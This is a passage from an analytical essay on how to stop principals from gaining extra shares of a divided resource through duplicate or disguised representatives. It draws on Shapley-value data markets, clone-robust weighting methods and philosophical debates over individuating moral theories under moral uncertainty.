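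The Banzhaf value instead averages what a contributor adds over all possible sets of the other contributors, giving each set equal weight. If A has k accounts and B has one, each account adds value only to the set containing all the others, which is one of 2^k possible sets, so each account gets 1/2^k. A gets 1/2 with one account, 1/2 with two and 3/8 with three. These are the same shares as under Mechanism 1, the cake-cutting rule that halves every share for each extra name, and most of the value again goes to nobody when there are many accounts. Scaling the payments up to distribute the whole value would return A's share to k/(k + 1).

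### Paying by the cluster

Burnat and Davidson's own rule applies the Shapley value to clusters of data instead of accounts:

1. The organiser compares every pair of items and links those that seem to be copies. The evidence could be an exact match, a similarity score, a licence or a record of where the data came from.
2. All items connected by a chain of links form one cluster.
3. The organiser replaces each cluster with a standard version, for instance by deleting duplicates, so that ten copies of an example do not count ten times in training.
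4. The Shapley formula sets a payment for each cluster, and the accounts that contributed to a cluster share its payment.

They call this a quotient mechanism, after the mathematical term for treating equivalent things as one. They prove that a provider gains nothing from a manipulation if two conditions hold. First, the manipulation must leave the clusters and their standard versions unchanged. Second, the provider's accounts together must get the same fraction of each cluster's payment as its single honest account would have.

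The second condition is easy to violate. If a cluster contains data from one provider and g others, and the accounts share its payment equally, the provider can raise its fraction from 1/(g + 1) to h/(g + h) by using h accounts, so the problem of false names reappears inside the cluster. Sharing the payment in proportion to distinct items avoids this, provided the organiser has a fixed way to decide who owns an item that several accounts submitted. The items then work like claims, because spreading them over more accounts doesn't give a provider more of them.

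### How well clustering worked

To test the rule, Burnat and Davidson simulated eight providers with 60 examples each, and one provider cheated. They trained a simple classifier on the data to sort examples into four classes, and valued the data by the classifier's accuracy. The manipulation gain is the total payment to the cheater's accounts divided by what the cheater would have received honestly, so a gain of 1 means cheating made no difference. The table shows averages over 50 runs.

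| Manipulation | Shapley value per account | Clusters based on true ownership | Clusters based on similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact copies in several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Slightly altered copies in several accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Data split among three accounts, no copies | 1.60 | 1.00 | 1.61 |

Clustering by similarity worked as well against copies as knowing the true owners, but did nothing against a split without copies.

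The results depend on how similar two items must be before the organiser links them. In a test with film reviews, the gain from altered copies was 1.90 without clustering. The gain fell to 1.01 when the similarity threshold was between 0.78 and 0.90, where 1 is a perfect match. At 0.95 the organiser missed the copies, and the gain was 1.92. At 0.50 the organiser merged honest providers with each other and with the cheater, and the gain was 2.02.

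Loose thresholds are risky because links form chains. If P resembles Q and Q resembles R, all three end up in one cluster, even if P and R have little in common. With enough items, a few accidental links can join all the providers. Burnat and Davidson estimate a safe range by simulating this process beforehand. For a set of images not used to develop the method, they predicted that any threshold of 0.78 or higher would work. The gain was 1.70 at 0.75 and 1.00 at 0.80.

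They also compared the two kinds of error by starting from the true ownership of altered copies and adding mistakes at random. Removing 40% of the correct links raised the cheater's gain only from 0.96 to 1.13, presumably because a cluster holds together as long as some of its links survive. Adding false links between different providers with a probability of 40% raised the gain to 2.46, well above the 1.71 that the cheater gained without clustering. False merges also distorted the payments to honest providers much more than false splits did.

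Much of this damage came from splitting each cluster's payment equally among its accounts. With a false-link probability of 20%, the gain was 1.80 under equal splitting and 1.38 when each account's share was proportional to the items it owned.

False splits are not necessarily the smaller danger when dividing a resource among value systems. The Shapley formula bases a cluster's share on what it adds, and a copy wrongly placed in its own cluster may add little. But if every cluster gets an equal share, one such copy raises its group's total against a single rival from 1/2 to 2/3.

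### A clean split leaves nothing to compare

When a provider splits its examples among three accounts without repeating any, the items in one account may be no more similar to those in the other two than to other providers' data. Changing the threshold cannot fix this. At a threshold of 0.85, the gain from a clean split was 1.84, higher than without clustering, because the organiser put the cheater's accounts in the same clusters as honest providers. Detecting a clean split requires evidence about the accounts themselves, such as who owns them, so the organiser again needs identity checks.

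Even a perfect match between two accounts doesn't show who owns them. Burnat and Davidson point out that the organiser receives the same report whether one provider controls two identical accounts or two independent providers submitted identical data.

Another defence against clean splits is to pay for items instead of accounts. In the simulation, paying the same amount for every example reduced the gain from a clean split to 1.00, but the gain from copying was still 1.77. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) deals with a similar manipulation, the "shell company attack", in which one group of data owners divides into several. In its motivating example, two groups have 100 examples each, and the second splits into two, three or four companies. As Burnat and Davidson describe it, the remedy gives each group the sum of its items' individual Shapley values, so regrouping the same items cannot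 change the total. Burnat and Davidson suggest merging copies first and then paying for the items that remain, but they don't prove that the combination works when different owners share a cluster.

Value systems have no obvious counterpart to these items. A set of goals can be split into parts that are each a complete value system, whereas splitting a dataset leaves fewer examples in each part. Suppose a principal wants half of its resources to go to wilderness and half to art. It could enter one representative who wants only wilderness and another who wants only art. Because their goals have nothing in common, a comparison of goals would put them in separate clusters, and the principal would get 2/3 against a single rival instead of 1/2. Unless the organiser knew who sent the pair, it could not tell them apart from two honest groups with the same goals.

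### Near-copies and gradual weights

Tideman's definition applies only to perfect clones. If even one voter had ranked Tideman between Michelle and Charlotte, the two would no longer have been clones. Clusters based on a similarity threshold tolerate small differences, but a tiny change can still move a representative from one cluster to another. Researchers have therefore looked for weights that change gradually as two things become more alike.

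In *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) apply this to training chatbots. Developers often ask people which of two answers they prefer, and use the replies to fit a score for every answer. With the standard method, adding a near-copy of an existing answer can change the scores substantially. Procaccia and colleagues instead weight each answer by the fraction of all possible answers that are closer to it than to any other answer in the data, and prove that a sufficiently close copy then has almost no effect on the scores.

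They tested both methods on descriptions of Paris, with a language model playing people who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. Adding near-copies moved the top score from romance to art under the standard method, while the weighted method's scores hardly changed. The test shows that copies can cause this problem, but not how often they do. As in Tideman's paper, the copies here are copies of options, so the method would not stop someone from adding copies of the people who judge the answers.

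A small example in the paper also shows that these weights would be a poor way to divide a resource, because a newcomer could take almost all of another party's share by imitating it. Suppose the possible answers form a square with sides of length 1, and the data contains the corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). Their weights are 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding (0.9, 1), a near-copy of the third answer, lowers the first two weights to 0.34 and 0.24, so the near-copies together have only slightly more weight than the original had alone. But the newcomer's weight is 0.395, and the original's falls to 0.025.

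Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2025), in *Clone-Robust Weights in Metric Spaces*, make a similar objection and require near-copies to get nearly equal weights. They mainly want to prevent a benchmark for AI models from giving a skill too much weight because many similar tasks test it. They find that this requirement conflicts with another natural one, that adding near-copies should barely change the total weight of the group they join.

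Suppose O is far from P, Q and R, which are all nearly the same. If Q and R are much closer to each other than to P, the second requirement means treating Q and R almost as one. O then gets 1/2, P gets 1/4, and Q and R get 1/8 each. If P, Q and R are equally far apart, symmetry gives them 1/6 each. As the three move closer together, the two arrangements become practically the same, but P still gets 1/4 in the first and 1/6 in the second. In the first arrangement, P also keeps twice the weight of Q or R, even though they are almost identical to it.

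Berriaud and Wattenhofer keep the equal treatment of near-copies and require only that a new element have almost no effect on the weights of distant elements. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each element. For every point inside at least one ball, they divide one vote equally among the elements whose balls contain it.

To see what this does to false names, put A and B far apart on a line and use a radius of 1. Each ball is an interval of length 2, so A and B get half each. If A adds a second name at a distance d of at most 2 from its first, A's intervals cover a length of 2 + d, and A gets

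(2 + d)/(4 + d)

in total. An exact copy at d = 0 brings no gain. At d = 0.2, A gets 52%, compared with 67% under division per head. The full gain returns only at d = 2, where the two intervals no longer overlap. Under a similarity threshold, A's share would jump from 50% to 67% as soon as the distance passed the threshold.

This makes small disguises less profitable, but a principal that spreads its names widely enough can still get nearly the whole resource. It has more room to spread them when value systems can differ in more ways. If they could differ on ten questions with two possible answers each, and one different answer were enough to separate two balls, 1,024 names would fit without overlap. The method also requires someone else to supply the measure of distance. Berriaud and Wattenhofer suggest that such weights could limit the influence of false identities once someone has detected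 them, so the weights don't replace detection.

### From copied data to copied goals

Clustering is in some ways easier for value systems than for data. A data market has to know whether two identical accounts belong to one provider or two, because independent providers may each deserve to be paid. A rule that gives every value system one share would merge identical representatives in either case. The division within a cluster also matters less, because representatives with the same impartial goals don't mind which of them holds the resources. The organiser could then stop requiring that near-copies be treated equally, and require only that adding them not increase their group's total. People with partly selfish goals would still care who got what, so the organiser would need a rule for dividing the cluster's share that doesn't reward extra names.

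Disguise is a greater problem with goals. A representative can report one goal, collect a share and then use it for another. The organiser could try to prevent this by holding representatives to the goals they reported, so that a disguise would have a cost. Suppose a principal faces m rival clusters whose use of resources is worthless to it. Besides its honest representative, it enters k others with different reported goals, each of which serves the principal's real goal with a fraction f of full efficiency. The resources it controls are then worth

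(1 + kf)/(m + 1 + k)

of the whole to it, compared with 1/(m + 1) if it enters only honestly. The disguises pay whenever f is greater than 1/(m + 1). Against one rival, a disguised goal must serve the real one at least half as well. Against nine, anything above a tenth is enough.

A principal can also gain by causing its rivals to be merged. Suppose A, B and C each have one cluster. If A enters representatives whose reported goals lie between those of B and C, the chain of links may join B and C into one cluster. A's original representative would then get 1/2 instead of 1/3, and the new ones might also collect part of the merged cluster's share. The theorem about quotient mechanisms doesn't cover this, because the manipulation changes the clusters.

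Even without false representatives, everyone has a reason to argue that their rivals are alike and their own allies are different, because each merger leaves fewer clusters to share the resource.

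## Deciding which representatives share a value system

When a group divides a resource, the most relevant test of whether two representatives share a value system is whether one would mind if the other received a share in its place. Two representatives can have the same code, belong to the same religion or make the same choices and still disagree about what to do with a galaxy. Asking whether they would mind identifies most of the allies that a principal could benefit from adding, but representatives often have a reason to lie in response.

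### Four criteria

Declared allegiance is the easiest criterion to apply. The organiser asks each representative which value system it belongs to and groups those who give the same answer. But representatives who would gain from being grouped separately can give different answers.

A common origin is harder to disguise. The organiser could look for shared code or records of who copied whom. Conserved claims depend on this kind of evidence. But a shared origin is at most a clue to what two minds want now, because copies can diverge over time and unrelated minds can have the same values.

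The organiser could also give everyone the same list of decisions and compare their choices, but people with opposite goals sometimes choose alike. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, imagine a donor unsure whether to accept a moral theory that favours more births or one that favours fewer. If she splits her money between a fertility charity and a contraception charity, the effects cancel out. Supporters of either theory would prefer that she give it all to bed nets against malaria. If the two sides agreed to that, anyone who saw only the donations would conclude that they had the same goal.

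The *resource test* measures how much a representative values resources in another's hands. Let t be the amount in its own hands that it considers as good as one unit in the other's. If t is 1, the representative doesn't care which of them gets the unit. If t is 0, the other's share is worth nothing to it, and if t is negative, it would rather the unit went to nobody than to the other. Two representatives share a value system by this test if t is 1 in both directions.

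The definition of false-name-proofness compares what a principal gets under one name with the total value of what all its names receive, so it already assumes that the principal cares equally about a share under any of them. Suppose A and B would get half of a resource each, and then a second representative joins A's side, so that all three get 1/3. A's result rises from 1/2 to 2/3 if A counts the newcomer's share as its own, but falls to 1/3 if that share is worth nothing to A. A breaks even when it values the newcomer's share half as much as its own (t = 1/2). Against m rivals, A breaks even when t is 1/(m + 1), the same threshold as for disguised goals in the previous section. A test that merges only representatives with t = 1 would therefore miss many allies that A gains from adding, so it is better to measure t than to make a yes-or-no judgment.

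### Copies, strangers, sects and chains

| Criterion | Two copies of an egoist | Two total utilitarians who have never met | Two sects of one religion | The ends of a long chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared allegiance | Together, if both say "egoist" | Together | Depends on the label | Depends on the label |
| Common origin or code | Together | Apart | Together | Together, if each was copied from the last |
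| Similar choices | Depends on how one describes the choices | Together | Together on most questions | Apart |
| Resource test | Apart | Together, if they agree on details | Partly together | Apart |

The two egoists have identical code and, in one sense, want the same thing, since each wants resources for itself. But a galaxy for one does nothing for the other. Suppose Ann, an egoist, would split a resource equally with Ben. If she makes a copy and all three get equal shares, her share drops to 1/3, so she has no reason to make it. The resource test correctly classifies this copy as not being a false name for Ann, although Ben's share also drops to 1/3 if she makes it anyway.

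The answer may change if the organiser asks Ann before the copying. At that point she may expect to continue as both people and care equally about each. She would then see copying as a gain from 1/2 to 2/3, even though the two people who wake up afterwards will be rivals. The organiser therefore has to question the mind that decides whether to copy, at the time it decides.

The two utilitarians are an easier case, provided they agree. If one would fill a galaxy with a kind of mind that the other considers only 80% as valuable per star, then t is 0.8. The gap might come from different values or from different beliefs about which minds are happiest, and the resource test can't distinguish the two. This doesn't matter for removing the gain from extra names, because that gain depends only on how good the other's use of the resource seems. It matters more if one thinks that a mistake about the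 facts should not give anyone a separate share.

Two sects can differ greatly in how much they value resources held by the other. A tolerant sect might think a galaxy held by a strict sect is 90% as good as one it holds itself, while the strict sect regards the tolerant one as worse than unbelievers. The tolerant sect would then gain from sponsoring new branches of the strict one. This tactic works if the organiser merges sects only when their approval is mutual. But if one-way approval is enough, anyone could shrink a stranger's share by claiming to admire the stranger's goals.

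The same person can also pass the test for some galaxies and fail it for others. Someone with a few private projects and otherwise utilitarian goals would want the first galaxy for themselves, but might not care which utilitarian got the rest.

Any criterion that allows partial similarity has a problem with chains, in which each representative is close to the next but the first and last may have nothing in common. *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus* (Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer, 2026) addresses this problem in social media feeds, where a campaign can use AI to post thousands of variations on one claim. The method links all posts within some distance of each other and treats two linked posts as equivalent only if they have the same links to all the others. In the simplest version, every class of equivalent posts gets the same total weight. The method repeats this for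 every distance up to a limit and averages the results.

Suppose five representatives stand at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 on a scale of values, and a rival is very far away. If the organiser links neighbours and merges everyone connected by a chain of links, the five become one cluster and the rival gets half. Under the method of Berriaud and colleagues, the same links leave five separate classes, because no two of the five have the same neighbours, so the rival gets 1/6. Averaging evenly over all linking distances from 0 to 4 raises the rival's share only to about 19%. A principal who spaced five representatives along the scale would therefore get nearly as much as under division per head. Merging the whole chain would prevent that, but it would force people at opposite ends to share one portion.

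### When one theory becomes two

Philosophers who write about moral uncertainty have argued over a similar problem for years. Someone who follows My Favourite Theory acts only on the moral theory that seems most likely, so they have to know what counts as one theory.

MacAskill and Ord (2018), in *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, describe Sophie, who can kill one person to save ten. She has 60% credence in utilitarianism, which permits the killing, and 40% in a theory that forbids it. Under My Favourite Theory, she may kill. Then she notices that she had been treating two slightly different forms of utilitarianism as one, and that she has 30% credence in each. The theory that forbids killing is now her favourite, so she must not kill, although both forms of utilitarianism still permit it. In a similar example from the Happier Lives Institute, a research charity, a diner should switch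 from meat to salad on realising that consequentialism comes in two versions.

Under My Favourite Theory, subdividing a theory hurts it, much as similar candidates take votes from each other in plurality voting. When every value system gets an equal share, subdividing a value system helps it, much as a party can gain under the Borda count by adding candidates. In both cases, the result depends on how finely someone draws the distinctions.

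In 2014, Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman proposed a standard to defend My Favourite Theory. Two theories count as one if a person is sure they will never differ on a choice she faces, and as two otherwise. This gives Sophie a definite answer once she knows whether her two forms of utilitarianism could ever differ on a choice she faces.

MacAskill and Ord object that the standard is so fine that nobody would have more than a tiny credence in any theory. In their example, Tracy must choose between a larger total benefit and a slightly smaller one that is spread more equally. She is almost certain of prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to benefits for people who are worse off, but she doesn't know exactly how much. She therefore has 1% credence in each of 98 versions of prioritarianism and 2% in utilitarianism. The 98 versions agree about this choice and differ only in a few rare cases.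 Under My Favourite Theory with the fine standard, she should still follow utilitarianism.

Gustafsson (2022), in *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, replies that this objection must rest on one of two ideas. One is that people should do whatever is most likely to be right, a rule called My Favourite Option. This rule doesn't depend on how one divides up theories, but following it can lead a person through a series of trades to a worse option than the one they started with. MacAskill and Ord themselves show this with the example of Ursula, who spreads her credence almost evenly over three theories. She trades option A for B, B for C and C for A′, because two of the three theories favour each trade, even though all three agree that A′ is worse than A.

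The other idea is that the 98 versions belong together. But if they do, Gustafsson argues, then there is some non-arbitrary way of grouping theories, and defenders of My Favourite Theory can adopt it. He adds that a theory with an arbitrary number in it may deserve a low credence anyway. (He now rejects My Favourite Theory for a different reason, which is that it can recommend a series of choices with worse expected results according to every theory one finds plausible.)

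In *Moral Uncertainty*, MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020) answer an earlier, unpublished reply by Gustafsson. They deny that their objection assumes a conscientious person would never do what is almost certainly wrong when something almost certainly right is available. Their own view conflicts with that principle, because it sometimes lets a small chance of a very serious wrong determine what a person should do.

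Gustafsson seems right that anyone who wants to group Tracy's 98 theories must explain what makes them a group. He doesn't provide an explanation, though he mentions Christian Tarsney's proposal to pool theories whose contents allow comparisons of how much is at stake. The resource test could also explain the grouping. If each theory had a representative, each representative would regard money controlled by another as very nearly as good as its own. The fine standard separates the theories because of a rare disagreement, while the resource test also takes into account how little that disagreement matters.

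### Weights that follow credence

Several other approaches to moral uncertainty avoid the problem by weighting credence instead of theories. In *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, Newberry and Ord (2021) imagine a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to one's credence in it. In their example of the individuation problem, someone has 90% credence in utilitarianism, spread equally over ten versions, and 10% in egoism. My Favourite Theory would follow egoism, because each version of utilitarianism has only 9%. In a parliament of 100, the ten versions together have 90 delegates. Newberry and Ord suggest letting each option win with a probability equal to its share of the vote. If the versions agree, their option wins 90% of the time, whether they are counted as ten theories or one.

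In bargaining, the weights work as exponents. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, choose the option with the highest product of the theories' gains, each raised to the power of one's credence in that theory. If a theory with credence 0.6 gets a share x of some resource and its only rival gets the rest, the product is

x^0.6 × (1 − x)^0.4,

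which is highest at x = 0.6. Replacing the theory with two identical copies that have credences of 0.3 changes nothing, because x^0.3 × x^0.3 = x^0.6. In the ordinary Nash bargain of the earlier sections, each new representative brought another full exponent of 1 with it, which is why k of them could take k/(k + 1).

The two halves' combined share stays at 60% even if they want different things. If they get separate shares x and y, the product x^0.3 × y^0.3 × (1 − x − y)^0.4 is highest when each gets 30%. Nobody has to decide whether the halves are one theory or two, at least when each theory's gain is proportional to its share and it would get nothing without an agreement. With other kinds of gains the total can shift, but an exact copy still makes no difference.

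Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, gives each theory ownership of a part of one's resources in proportion to one's credence in it. This lets him define theories as finely as possible. He treats a moral theory as a complete and consistent set of claims about every moral fact, so two theories that differ on one trivial question are different. If every such theory got an equal share, a principal could keep producing new ones to gain more shares. Under Lloyd's rule, a new version only takes over part of the credence that its supporters already had in the old one. Kaczmarek and colleagues use the same proportions as the starting point for bargaining, with one representative for each theory. Because resources are divided by credence, the number of representatives doesn't affect the initial division.

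This protection fails if the credences themselves come from counting theories. Someone who gives equal credence to every theory on a list can raise their credence in utilitarianism from 1/2 to 2/3 by listing it twice. Lloyd describes a similar habit among investors. People offered four bond funds and one stock fund often put four-fifths of their savings into bonds, and they often put four-fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed.

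Negotiations also raise a problem of individuation. Lloyd points out that under Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining approach, it matters a lot whether one treats a series of decisions as a single negotiation or several.

One person's credences always add up to 100%, but nothing similar limits the total support for value systems in a population that can copy itself. A fixed supply of claims could set such a limit, because a group's share would then not depend on how many value systems the organiser counted in it. A rule that gives every value system the same share has no such fixed total, so somebody has to judge which value systems are the same.

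### Ways to look different

A principal can most easily make its representatives appear different by having them say they are. Two representatives with identical goals could each claim that the other's share is worth nothing to them. The organiser could discourage this by sometimes allocating the resource according to their answers. Suppose A's two representatives face one rival. With some probability p, the organiser ignores the rival and lets A's first representative choose between taking 90% of the resource itself and giving all of it to the second. Otherwise, the organiser divides the resource by cluster and uses the answer to decide whether the two belong in the same cluster.

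An honest representative chooses the full amount for its partner. If it lies, it loses 10% of the resource when the choice is real but raises A's total from 1/2 to 2/3 when it isn't. Lying stops benefiting A only when 0.1p is at least (1 − p)/6, so p must be at least 62.5%. The rival would then get nothing most of the time. The organiser could lower p to 25% by offering the first representative only half of the resource, but then everyone with t above 1/2, including partial allies, would give the same answer.

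Other differences are real but trivial. In *The Matrix*, Neo has to choose between a blue pill, which ends the story, and a red pill, which shows him the truth. In Berriaud and Wattenhofer's parody, Morpheus keeps adding pills that work like the red one, except that one comes with $100 and another with a different hair colour. A principal could likewise give each copy a random favourite colour, accent and taste in music. The copies would then look quite different in a comparison of whole personalities, but not in the resource test, as long as none of them wanted to spend galaxies on its favourite colour.

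Berriaud and colleagues prove that a principal gains little under their method from creating variants that differ very slightly, however many it creates. Suppose there are initially n representatives, and all the variants lie within a distance ρ of one of them. If the method averages evenly over distances up to α, the simplest version limits the campaign's total weight to what the original and everyone within α of it had before, plus 2n²ρ/α. With ten representatives and variants within a ten-thousandth of α, the second term is 2 percentage points. At a hundredth of α it is 200 percentage points, so the theorem no longer rules anything out. An attacker has to make variants that are further apart to get past the limit.

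Engineered minds are the hardest case because their differences are both real and useful to whoever made them. In the previous section, a principal who wanted wilderness and art sent one representative for each. If these are newly designed minds, the first may truly care only about wilderness and the second only about art. Both would pass a lie detector, and the resource test would correctly show that neither values the other's share. But the principal values both, and the organiser has to find and ask the principal to discover this. The organiser therefore still needs records of who made or paid for each representative, even when using the resource test.

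### A graded discount

When similarity is a matter of degree, the organiser can reduce weights gradually instead of merging. As an illustration, suppose k representatives all have the same similarity s to one another, where s runs from 0 for nothing in common to 1 for identical values. Let each have the weight

1/(1 + s(k − 1)).

In the denominator, the representative itself counts as 1 and each of the others counts as s. If s is 0, each representative has full weight. If s is 1, the k representatives share the weight of one. For values of s in between, their total weight is k/(1 + s(k − 1)), which rises with k but never exceeds 1/s. At s = 0.8, three representatives have a total weight of 3/2.6, or about 1.15, and the total cannot exceed 1.25 however many representatives are added.

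| Similarity | Total weight of 3 | Total weight of 10 | Limit | Limit of the group's share against one rival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 10 | none | 100% |
| 0.2 | 2.14 | 3.57 | 5 | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.82 | 2 | 67% |
| 0.8 | 1.15 | 1.22 | 1.25 | 56% |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 50% |

The formula fits the resource test well. Suppose s equals t, the value each representative places on a unit of the resource held by another member of its group. Each representative then counts its own weight fully and the weight of each of the k − 1 others at s. The sum is (1 + s(k − 1)) times the individual weight, which is 1, the same as if it had come alone. But the group's total weight has grown, so each unit of weight brings a smaller part of the resource, and no representative gains by adding partial allies, however many there are. For example, three representatives at s = 0.8 against one rival get 54%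 of the resource as a group, but each member values that outcome at only 46% of the whole, compared with 50% if it had come alone.

This result depends on accurate measurements of similarity. If the representatives are identical but are measured as 80% similar, their principal values everything they get, and their combined share can approach 56%. The calculation also assumes that all members of the group are equally similar. Suppose P and R each have a similarity of 0.8 to Q but only 0.6 to each other. Against nine unrelated rivals, Q would get 10% alone. If P and R join, Q values the outcome at 10.3%, because P and R keep more weight than they would if they were more similar to each other. The discount does not reduce the weight of the representatives for wilderness and art, because their similarity is 0.

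A long chain of representatives also gets more weight than a tight group of the same size. If similarity falls by 0.2 with each step, ten representatives in a chain have a total weight of about 2.5 and get 71% against one rival. Ten who are all 80% similar to each other get 55%. The difference may be reasonable if the chain is ten honest people, since the two ends have nothing in common. But a principal near the middle of the chain could use the same arrangement to support several projects it likes.

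### Wrongful mergers and the choice of a judge

Suppose 100 participants have different values, and the organiser wrongly puts two of them in one cluster. There are then 99 clusters, and those two participants each get about 0.5% of the resource instead of 1%. If the organiser instead misses a copy and counts one participant as two, the other 99 each lose only about a hundredth of their share. A wrongful merger therefore does much more harm to its victims than a single missed copy does to anyone. But a principal whose first copy goes undetected can make more, and a thousand undetected copies would leave each of the other 99 with 0.09% of the resource.

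A graded discount reduces the harm from small errors. If the organiser wrongly finds a similarity of 0.3 between the two honest participants, each loses 23% of its weight instead of half. But a discount for every slight resemblance would lower nearly everyone's weight, since most people agree about something.

Even a correct merger reduces the share of people who reached the same values independently. Ten utilitarians who had never met would get 10/11 of a resource against one rival if the organiser counted persons. If they truthfully report that they don't mind which of them holds it, they are merged and get 1/2. Ten others who feel the same way but deny it may keep the larger share. The resource test can therefore penalise honesty more than agreement, unless lying is risky enough.

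Someone also has to choose the measure of similarity. Berriaud and colleagues say that platforms should choose it openly and by agreement, because the income of media companies may depend on it. Agreement would be harder to reach with 20 billion galaxies at stake, and any judge would have values of its own. A utilitarian might consider two religions similar and two kinds of utilitarianism very different, while a religious believer might think the opposite. Participants would accept a measure more easily before they knew which groups it would merge, but anyone who could still create representatives afterwards would design them to fit the measure.

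The judge could presume different things about representatives depending on when they came into existence. People who existed before the division was announced could count separately unless someone proved that they were fronts for the same principal, since they had little reason to arrange their differences in advance. Representatives made later could share their maker's portion until they showed that the maker did not value what they would do with their own. This would stop most engineered differences, but a new mind whose maker approved of its goals would never get its own portion, even if it had arrived at those goals independently.
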